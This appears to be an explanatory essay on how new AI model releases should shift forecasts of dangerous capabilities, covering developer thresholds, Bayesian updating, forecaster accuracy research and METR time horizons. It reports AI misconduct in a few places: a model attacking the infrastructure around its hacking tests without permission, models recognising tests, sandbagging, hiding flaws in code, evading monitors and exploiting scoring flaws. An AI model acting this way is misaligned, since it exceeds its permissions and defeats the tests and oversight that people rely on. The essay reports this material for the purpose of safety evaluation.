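# How successive model releases should update forecasts of when AI systems become dangerous

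## What is being forecast when people ask when AI becomes dangerous?

Forecasts of dangerous AI are estimates of when AI systems will be able to cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer networks. AI companies, governments and independent researchers make them to judge how soon safeguards must be ready. Much of the evidence comes from released models, since testers can compare each new model with earlier ones. How far a release should move a forecast depends first on which event the forecast is about, and people who disagree about dates often have different events in mind.

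### Capability, propensity and harm

A model's capabilities are what it can do. Its propensities are what it tends to do without being told to, or despite being told not to. Harm is what results in the world, and much of it depends on people, specifically on who gets access to the model and how fast defenders fix the weaknesses that attackers find.

Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's next model, Astra, was well ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure without permission instead of doing the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

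Testers can be more certain of a model's capability than of its propensity. A successful break-in shows that the model is capable of one, but good behavior in a test may only mean that the model recognized the test. In a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe behavior that undermines human control, such as awareness of being tested, as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

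Dates for harm are even harder to forecast, because forecasters must first decide how much harm counts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, sets a threshold that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses alongside it, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under a looser definition, the date has already passed. Bengio and colleagues report steep growth in misuse of AI, particularly for cyberattacks and sexual abuse material.

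Capability is the main subject here because tests measure it best, and because a model that cannot do something will not do it, whatever its tendencies. But a model can reach a dangerous capability without a disaster following. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra on September 3, 2026, even though the model had reached the company's highest level of concern for cyberattack, because the company judged the safeguards sufficient.

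### The dangers that developers track

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if someone misused the system or if it acted against its operators' wishes. Four such capabilities get most of the attention, though AI companies' lists differ.

For biological and chemical weapons, the worry is uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known agent, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate threshold for new weapons, which a model meets if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of these specialists. Because uplift depends on both the person and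 the model, testing the model alone measures it only indirectly.

For cyberattack, the forecast is about how much of an operation a model can carry out without skilled people. OpenAI's framework has included thresholds for this from the start, while Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate row for cyberattack.

Automated AI research is indirectly dangerous because a model that speeds up the development of better models could bring all the other dangers forward, perhaps faster than anyone can prepare for them. Companies set different thresholds for it. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at double the earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress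 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A forecast date for "automated AI research" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies whose definition applies.

The remaining danger is a system that acts on its own against the people running it, for instance by hiding flaws in the code it writes or evading the software that monitors it. Anthropic's threshold for this danger applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Because the threshold depends partly on use, a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without releasing a new one. OpenAI also has levels for loss of control, but calls most of them exploratory.

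### From a danger to a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or government, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which state what protections must be in place if a model has certain capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, paired levels of capability with required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic has since loosened the arrangement. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers might set the pace.

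OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack is one of the more concrete danger thresholds. A model can reach it by producing working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Even this wording is open to interpretation, because it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

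Most thresholds are vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and several of the documents have changed since. The wording now has some legal weight, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

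The thresholds that forecasters use keep changing. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for both AI research and new weapons. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would also revise its framework. A forecast of when a model will cross "the threshold" therefore needs to specify which version of the policy or framework it refers to.

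A forecast also needs a rule for deciding when the threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had seen private data, found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its AI research threshold by July 15. Anthropic had estimated that the acceleration was below the required doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. One day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, but people who had bet on the crossing date would have disagreed about who won.

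### What a timeline states

A timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution over dates, of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone asks a forecaster when a company will first have a model that meets a particular threshold, and the forecaster answers as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Period | Chance that the milestone falls in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
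|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 28% | 28% |
| 2028 | 22% | 50% |
| 2029 | 12% | 62% |
| 2030 | 8% | 70% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 85% |
| 2036–2045 | 10% | 95% |
| Later, or never | 5% | |

The median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%, here the end of 2028, and other percentiles are defined the same way. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the 10th percentile falls in spring 2027 and the 90th at the end of 2040. The distribution has a long tail of later dates, as timelines usually do, because the milestone cannot arrive before now but could be delayed for decades.

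This forecaster gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028, which is therefore the median date. The forecaster puts only 22% on 2028 itself and thinks 2027 more likely, so a newspaper that reported the milestone as "expected in 2028" would be wrong in the ordinary sense of the word. It would also be wrong in the statistical sense, in which the expected date is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability. A few very late dates can make that average much later. If the last 5% of the probability falls in 2060, the average is early 2032, and if it falls in 2100, the average is early 2034. If "never" is a real possibility, there is no average date. The median stays at the end of 2028 in all these cases, which is one reason forecasters prefer it.

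If a company reads "expected in 2028" and plans to have its safeguards ready on January 1 of that year, it has a 28% chance of being too late, according to the forecast. For planning safeguards, the 10th percentile is often more useful than the median. New evidence doesn't always move the two percentiles together. A result that removes a near-term obstacle can add probability to 2027 while barely changing the chance of a delay past 2035.

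### What counts as a release, and what a test shows

A release can bring a large jump in capability even when it is an intermediate version, with a decimal point or suffix in its name, rather than a new generation such as GPT-6 after GPT-5. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's scores on a set of hacking exercises, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI had already explained in its Preparedness Framework that such steps might come more often because advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than older methods needed.

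The most capable model at any moment may be one that the public has not seen. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, then still an internal model. It was unusual to announce this before release, and outsiders often learn of a new ability only at launch. Other models have weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that anyone can download and modify. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models lag the leading ones by 3 to 12 months. The same ability may therefore appear inside a company on one date, reach the market on another, and be beyond anyone's control on a third, so forecasters should specify which date they mean.

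Most of what outsiders know about a model's abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. A score is usually a lower bound on ability because it depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt per problem records 20%. An attacker using the same model who can make ten independent attempts, and can easily tell which one worked, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Better tools can raise the success rate further months after release. A model can also lower the tester's figure by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

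OpenAI's governance framework treats a one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". The company also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did this with Astra in August, when it tightened security and paused some work on the model before it had finished testing. It did not conclude that Astra had met the threshold until September 1.

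The lower bound can fail if a model saw the answers in training, a worry that led OpenAI to build a fresh set of more recent software flaws for Astra. More often, the score is sound but the benchmark is only a proxy for something else. Solving hacking puzzles is not the same as attacking a defended company, and OpenAI concedes that a strong result on some of its tests does not establish that a model has reached the threshold. A weak result on an easy test is good evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard to get the model to do well.

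Astra went from its first public warning to release in 27 days. New models now come weeks apart, each with dozens of scores. Some scores are on benchmarks the previous model had nearly completed. Others are summary measures, such as the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Almost all the scores will be higher than the previous model's, and a forecaster has to decide which increases, if any, should change the predicted date of dangerous AI.

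## How much should an expected release change a forecast?

A new model that beats its predecessor on every benchmark may be no reason to change a forecast, because the forecast may already have assumed that improvement. The result should change the forecast only if it was more probable under one view of the future than under another. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the change, and many disagreements about how to react to a release are about which probabilities to put into the rule.

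### Bayes' rule on a single test

Suppose a forecaster has two possibilities in mind. On the fast path, AI reaches some dangerous threshold within two years, and on the slow path it takes much longer. The forecaster gives the fast path a probability of 0.30. A company is about to run a new model through a certain test, and the forecaster thinks it will pass with probability 0.9 if the world is on the fast path and 0.6 if it is on the slow one. (These are made-up numbers.)

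The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. The odds on the fast path start at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A pass has probability 0.9 on the fast path and 0.6 on the slow one, so its ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds of the fast path from 0.43 to 0.64. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 0.64/1.64, or 0.39. A failure has probability 0.1 on the fast path and 0.4 on the slow one, so its ratio is 0.25. It would lower the odds from 0.43 to 0.11 and the probability to 0.10.

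The forecaster expected a pass, with an overall probability of 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6, or 0.69. A pass raises the forecast by 9 percentage points, from 0.30 to 0.39, and a failure lowers it by 20, to 0.10. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.69 × 0.39 + 0.31 × 0.10, or 0.30, the same as the original forecast.

An expected result therefore moves the forecast a little, and its absence moves it more. This difference grows as the result becomes more certain. If the model had a 0.99 chance of passing on the fast path and 0.95 on the slow one, a pass would raise the probability of the fast path only from 0.30 to 0.31, while a failure would cut it to 0.08. Forecasters are in roughly this position when a company releases a new model that is expected to write better code than its old one, so a lack of improvement would change their forecasts more than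 an improvement would.

The more expected a result is, the less it can raise a forecast. A result with probability q can multiply a forecast by at most 1/q. The fast path has probability 0.30, so the probability of the fast path and a pass together is at most 0.30. Since a pass had probability 0.69, the forecast after a pass cannot exceed 0.30/0.69, or 0.43, whatever the test measures. Someone who was 80% sure of what a release would show can raise the forecast by at most a quarter of its earlier value when the release shows it.

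The update depends entirely on the 0.9 and the 0.6, and a forecaster who chooses them after seeing the result can reach almost any conclusion. They are also hard to choose well. A narrow pass and a near-perfect score may have quite different likelihood ratios, so a forecaster who considers only whether the model passed loses useful information.

Multiplying the ratios for every score in a release can also overstate the update. If a model passes five tests and each pass has a ratio of 1.5, multiplying them all takes the forecast from 0.30 to 0.76. This is correct only if, on each path, passing one test doesn't make passing the next more likely. But five coding benchmarks mostly measure the same skill. Once a model has passed the first, it is nearly certain to pass the others on both paths, so their ratios are close to 1 and the forecast should stay much nearer to 0.39, its value after one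 pass.

### Conservation of expected evidence

The average is 0.30 again because of conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after seeing the evidence. This follows because the probability of the fast path is the probability of "fast path and pass" plus the probability of "fast path and failure". Each of those terms is the probability of a result multiplied by the forecast one would hold after that result, so their sum is the weighted average of the later forecasts.

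*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the reasoning discussion site LessWrong, gives the rule's textbook names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. It also notes that the rule makes absence of evidence evidence of absence, which people often resist. A forecaster who would have treated a striking demonstration of hacking ability as alarming must treat a release without one as slightly reassuring. *Update Yourself Incrementally*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, adds that a small drop in confidence is no disaster for a view. Someone who correctly believes that a coin lands heads 95% of the time will still see tails about one toss in twenty, and can lower the probability slightly and wait for more tosses.

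Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* uses the same rule to limit how far anyone should expect their views to shift. The chance that a person's credence (the probability they give to a claim) will later grow k-fold or more is at most 1/k. Suppose the credence is p today, and c is the chance that it will later be at least k × p. Those cases add at least c × k × p to the average of the later credences, and the other cases add zero or more, since no probability is negative. The average must equal p, so c × k × p is at most p, and c is at most 1/k.

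The limit also holds if the credence reaches the higher value and later falls back, because the average can use the value it reached instead of the one it fell back to. So a person who gives an event a 1% chance should think it at most 50% likely that their credence will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%.

These limits are tight for people who give very low probabilities. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%. By Carlsmith's limit, someone at 0.12% should expect at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching 20%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift their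 beliefs the most. Questions can be compared only by the expected size of the shift, because the possible upward and downward shifts, weighted by their probabilities, always cancel out.

The limit applies only to increases in a probability. Someone at 20% can consistently expect a 75% chance of dropping to 10%, provided they also expect a 25% chance of rising to 50%. Large falls from near-certainty are still limited, because they are large increases in doubt. In Carlsmith's example, someone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%, since their doubt would have grown a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%.

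Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, disputes the rule. He argues that when evidence is hard to interpret, rational people can be unsure whether they have read it rationally, and can then predict which way their opinions will drift. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view against him. Much of the evidence about AI is ambiguous in this way. But a pass or a failure on a test whose scoring the forecaster agreed to beforehand is about as unambiguous as such evidence gets, so the rule is well justified for that kind of result.

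### People who grow more worried at every release

Carlsmith's essay begins with people he saw become much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4 and finding it better than the last model. He thinks this can be reasonable if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon, or if they had learned something else in the meantime, such as that experts were signing letters of concern. But if they had seen the trend and would have predicted a model about that good, the release gave them little new information, and he thinks they had usually failed to factor foreseeable progress into their earlier level of worry. He is writing about the probability of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, but the same arithmetic applies to forecasts of when a dangerous capability will arrive.

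He illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023. Suppose you are 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and you will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Someone who says 10% today but expects to say 50% once the model arrives is inconsistent. Someone who thinks about GPT-6 only in the abstract might guess 20% for the scary case and arrive at 18% overall, which is also inconsistent if they will say 50% when that case occurs.

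Such a person could accept a bad bet. They might agree now to sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 turns out scary. They currently put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, so the ticket seems worth $20 and the price looks good. If GPT-6 does turn out scary, their probability jumps to 50%, and they have to sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

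Carlsmith says he made this mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would be about 92% confident of things turning out fine if the systems arrived. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that when facing machines that could outthink people in science and strategy. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

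Carlsmith's explanation is that people can predict something in the abstract without reacting to it, then react strongly when they encounter it. The arithmetic shows only that today's estimate and tomorrow's are inconsistent, not which one to correct. Carlsmith raises this objection himself, with the example of someone afraid of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once on board, but shouldn't raise today's estimate because of that. He generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but he calls this a judgment call. For a model release, the answer seems to depend on what using the model adds. If it reveals abilities that the published scores missed, the later estimate deserves more weight. If it only makes known abilities vivid, there is a good case for keeping the earlier one.

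Forecasters can also put too much weight on consistency with their past estimates. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more sensible should not stay low to make the earlier number look well reasoned. Carlsmith's advice is to "just say oops" and move to the better estimate, since the old number may simply have been wrong. The 1/k limit is useful for checking today's forecast against the forecasts one can imagine making later, but it is a poor reason to keep an estimate one no longer believes.

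### When worry may rise predictably

The *direction* of a change can be predictable even when its average is zero. Carlsmith describes someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. They should be 99% sure of becoming slightly more confident, and the 1% chance of a complete reversal balances that out. In general, he thinks, people should expect evidence to move them toward what they already believe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should therefore expect to worry less over time, and if they worry more after every release, they have probably made a mistake.

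He allows an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. In the example, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile from now, you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign, and your estimated chance of dying will then rise to 10%, even though you still expect to survive. Some views about AI work the same way. A person may think that very capable AI will probably arrive but that the danger is small if it does. Each release that confirms very capable AI is coming makes that person more worried, until evidence comes in about how dangerous it would be.

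The exception applies only if the boat gives you no early clue to the size of the waterfall and the rise in probability is small. Going from 8% to 10% is a factor of 1.25, the largest increase that an outcome with an 80% probability permits. The exception doesn't justify jumping to 50% after passing the spot and seeing no sign.

### The dispute over steady drift

Yudkowsky went further, complaining that forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, creep in directions anyone could have predicted. He argued that a better reasoner would have made the whole jump years earlier, and that its beliefs would then have moved like a random walk, equally likely to go up or down at each step.

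Gregory Lewis replied that this is a stricter requirement than probability theory imposes. The theory fixes only the average of future forecasts, not the shape of their distribution. When the distribution is skewed, so that a small move one way is likely and a large move the other way is possible but unlikely, a forecast can move steadily in one direction for months without the forecaster having made a mistake.

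Questions with a deadline are the clearest case. Suppose the question is whether a company will announce within the next twelve months that a model has crossed a certain threshold, and the chance of an announcement each month is 5% if there hasn't been one already. With n months left and no announcement so far, the forecast should be 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Months left | Forecast if nothing has happened yet |
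|---|---|
| 12 | 46% |
| 9 | 37% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 0 | 0% |

In the first month there is a 95% chance that the forecast falls from 46% to 43%, and a 5% chance that it rises to 100%, so its expected value is still 46%. Over the whole year there is a 54% chance that nothing happens and the forecast falls to zero. A perfect forecaster's most likely record is therefore a steady decline, which an observer could easily mistake for stubbornness. Starting at 20% in anticipation of that decline would be a worse forecast.

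The same example applies to people who publish dates instead of probabilities. With a constant 5% chance per month and no deadline, the median is always about 14 months away. Each month without an announcement predictably moves the median date one month later. The average date does follow the rule. It starts 20 months out. After the first month it becomes either month 1, with a 5% chance, or month 21, with a 95% chance, which again averages to 20. AI timelines are usually medians, so a date that moves a month later every month is not by itself a sign of error.

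A forecast can also drift upward, even without a deadline. Suppose the forecaster at 0.30 sees four successive models each face a new test, with the same probabilities of passing as before, 0.9 on the fast path and 0.6 on the slow one. If all four pass, the forecast climbs from 0.30 to 0.39, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.68. No single pass was surprising, but the chance of all four was only 29%, so the forecaster learned a good deal from the run as a whole. Jumping to 0.68 at the start would have been a mistake, because in the other 71% of cases at least one model fails, and the forecast loses much of the gain or more.

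Lewis also warned against taking credit when the consensus moves toward one's own view. Suppose the consensus gives ten events a 90% chance each, and nine of them happen. Someone who said 99% every time will have seen the consensus move toward their view nine times out of ten, and will look like a visionary. Yet their Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error where lower is better, is 0.196 against the consensus's 0.180, because their extra error on the one miss was larger than the error they saved on the nine hits. People who expected fast AI progress may well have been right, but others moving toward their view doesn't prove it.

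Lewis has the stronger mathematical argument, but a weaker form of Yudkowsky's complaint still holds. Forecasters who update too slowly drift predictably, so drift is some evidence of slow updating, though not very strong evidence because skewed questions are so common.

Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers a forecast that starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time until it reaches 0 or 100%. This takes 2,500 steps on average, or four or five a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. One reply to the post describes an opposite case, also starting at 50%, in which a catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the next ten years and gives no warning. The forecast then typically changes by about a tenth of a point a week, and the only large move comes when the catastrophe happens.

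The two sides agreed that the answer depends on how evidence arrives. Some evidence about AI arrives gradually, even when releases come in jumps. The discussion includes a sketch of how this might happen with GPT-5, which had not yet been released. The company publishes benchmark results, the public tries the model a few weeks later, and other developers then build tools that bring out more of its ability. Perhaps a year later, an openly available model of similar strength lets outside researchers study its internals. A forecaster who makes one large revision on launch day and then stops has probably treated the first piece of evidence as all of it.

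### Testing whether beliefs move too much

If a forecast may legitimately drift or jump, it might seem impossible to tell good updating from bad without knowing what the forecaster knew. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to do it from the forecasts alone. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting more certain. The test compares two quantities for a series of forecasts p₀, p₁, …, pₙ:

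movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²

uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − pₙ(1 − pₙ)

Uncertainty is measured by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 and 100%. When a forecast changes from p₀ to p₁, its movement is the squared change, (p₁ − p₀)². For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average, whatever the kind of evidence. For a single step, movement minus uncertainty reduction is (2p₀ − 1)(p₀ − p₁). The first factor is fixed before the evidence arrives, and the second averages to zero by conservation of expected evidence.

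The fast-path example satisfies the equation even though a pass makes the forecaster less certain, by moving the forecast from 0.30 to 0.39, closer to 50%. After a pass, movement is 0.008 and uncertainty reduction is −0.028. After a failure, movement is 0.041 and uncertainty reduction is 0.123. Weighted by the probabilities of a pass (0.69) and a failure (0.31), both quantities average 0.019.

No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so the expected movement over the whole series is p₀(1 − p₀), or 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. Much larger totals are suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% will exceed a total of 2.69 at most 5% of the time, and they believe the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. A forecaster who swung between 35% and 65% at every release, adding 0.09 each time, would pass 1.31 after 15 swings and 2.69 after 30.

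Too little movement is much harder to detect. In the twelve-month example, the expected movement is 0.25, but a forecast that falls gradually from 46% to zero totals only 0.018. A perfect forecaster would most likely produce that same record, so one calm record doesn't show that a forecaster moved too little. The test needs many questions, and Augenblick and Rabin note that other methods are better at detecting a bias toward one outcome. This weakness matters for AI forecasts because the suspected error is often a bias toward alarm or dismissal.

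The test also requires probabilities. If a forecaster publishes only an expected value, such as an average arrival date, any sequence of changes could be rational, because observers can't tell how uncertain the forecaster was each time. Augenblick and Rabin show that movement in an expected value should match the fall in its variance, a measure of how widely the possible values spread. Judging whether a forecaster moved a date too far therefore requires knowing how wide the distribution was before and after the change.

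The test found that forecasts of geopolitical events made by 3,408 volunteers between 2011 and 2014 moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second. Random error in the reported numbers can inflate movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the error would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. Prices on a sports betting exchange moved about as much as the reduction in uncertainty justified.

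Excess movement might come from overreacting to minor news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, report that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters are like the people in these studies, they will overreact to the routine release that beats the last one by a few points, and underreact to the rare result they had thought very unlikely.

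### What accurate forecasters do

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of how forecasters revise, analyzed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. The forecasts came from a tournament on world politics that the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. People in the main sample made about two forecasts per question and on average moved by 20 percentage points at a time. The "superforecasters", whom the organizers picked for past accuracy, made about five per question and moved by 11 points.

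In the main sample, forecasters who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.29, against 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones. The two habits seem to help in different ways. People who made small updates had better forecasts from the start, so they had less to correct. People who updated often started no better than others but improved as the questions went on, and they read more of the news the site linked to.

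Smaller updates do not by themselves make forecasts more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates by 30% made errors up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved accuracy by about 0.3%, and 65% of the participants would have done better with larger updates. Small updates were a sign that a person's previous forecast was already reliable, so someone with a bad forecast gains nothing by making small updates too.

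The simulation suggests slight underreaction, but in the movement test, which Atanasov and colleagues also ran, most groups moved too much and only the small-step forecasters came close to the right amount. Both results can be true if many first forecasts were poor. Larger steps away from a poor first forecast improve the final one, even though a forecaster with a better start would have needed less movement.

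These habits may not carry over to AI. Half the tournament questions were open for 81 days or less, so forecasters could learn from regular feedback. A forecast of when AI will reach a dangerous threshold may run for years, and people may still dispute the answer at the end, as they did over Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The tournament also rewarded forecasters who expected little to happen, because 77% of the questions that asked whether something would change ended with the status quo intact. In AI, change is normal, so forecasters shouldn't start by assuming that things will stay as they are.

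Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in clinical drug trials, whose data become public in a few very informative steps. When they separately analyzed the minority of questions that either did not end in the status quo or did not depend on timing, the link between small updates and accuracy was no longer statistically significant, though that analysis also included far fewer forecasters. A model release can likewise reveal a lot at once. If it settles whether a model can do something dangerous, a forecaster who moves by the superforecasters' usual 11 points has moved far too little.

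## How is a series of releases turned into a trend?

To judge whether a release is surprising, forecasters usually compare it with an extrapolated trend, which is a curve fitted to past models' results and extended forward. A single benchmark rarely works for this, because 2019 models score close to zero on hard tests and 2026 models score close to 100% on easy ones. So forecasters mostly rely on two measures that span many generations of models, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

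### From timed tasks to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Some tasks have no reliable times, so METR uses experts' estimates for them.

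METR then gives the model six attempts at every task, with tools and generally the same instructions the humans had. Reviewers check suspicious runs, since a model can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

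Here h is the time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 (both numbers are invented). A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model has a 77% chance of success. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is 23%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

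The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

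The humans in the comparison also know little about the project beforehand, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. An experienced employee who knows the code might do a "two-hour" task much faster. The task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

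### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

When dates are measured in years, b is the number of doublings per year and 1/b is the doubling time. A straight line through the logarithms means the horizon grows exponentially.

In March 2025, METR reported that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. The peer-reviewed version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, kept the seven-month estimate and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, while noting that the trend may have sped up since 2024.

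In January 2026, METR revised the test and expanded it from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the doubling times before and after the revision.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The full trend didn't move, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The shorter trends became steeper, mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for early models and raised them for later ones, all of which had already been out for months or years. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The two fits also used slightly different sets of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

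Such numbers go out of date quickly. On January 3, 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, used Opus 4.5's figure of 4 hours 50 minutes as its example. Less than four weeks later, METR's estimate for the same model was 5 hours 20 minutes.

METR considers the new tasks an improvement but thinks their difficulty is probably distributed slightly differently, which would mean the two versions measure slightly different things. The new set has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the rest are estimates.

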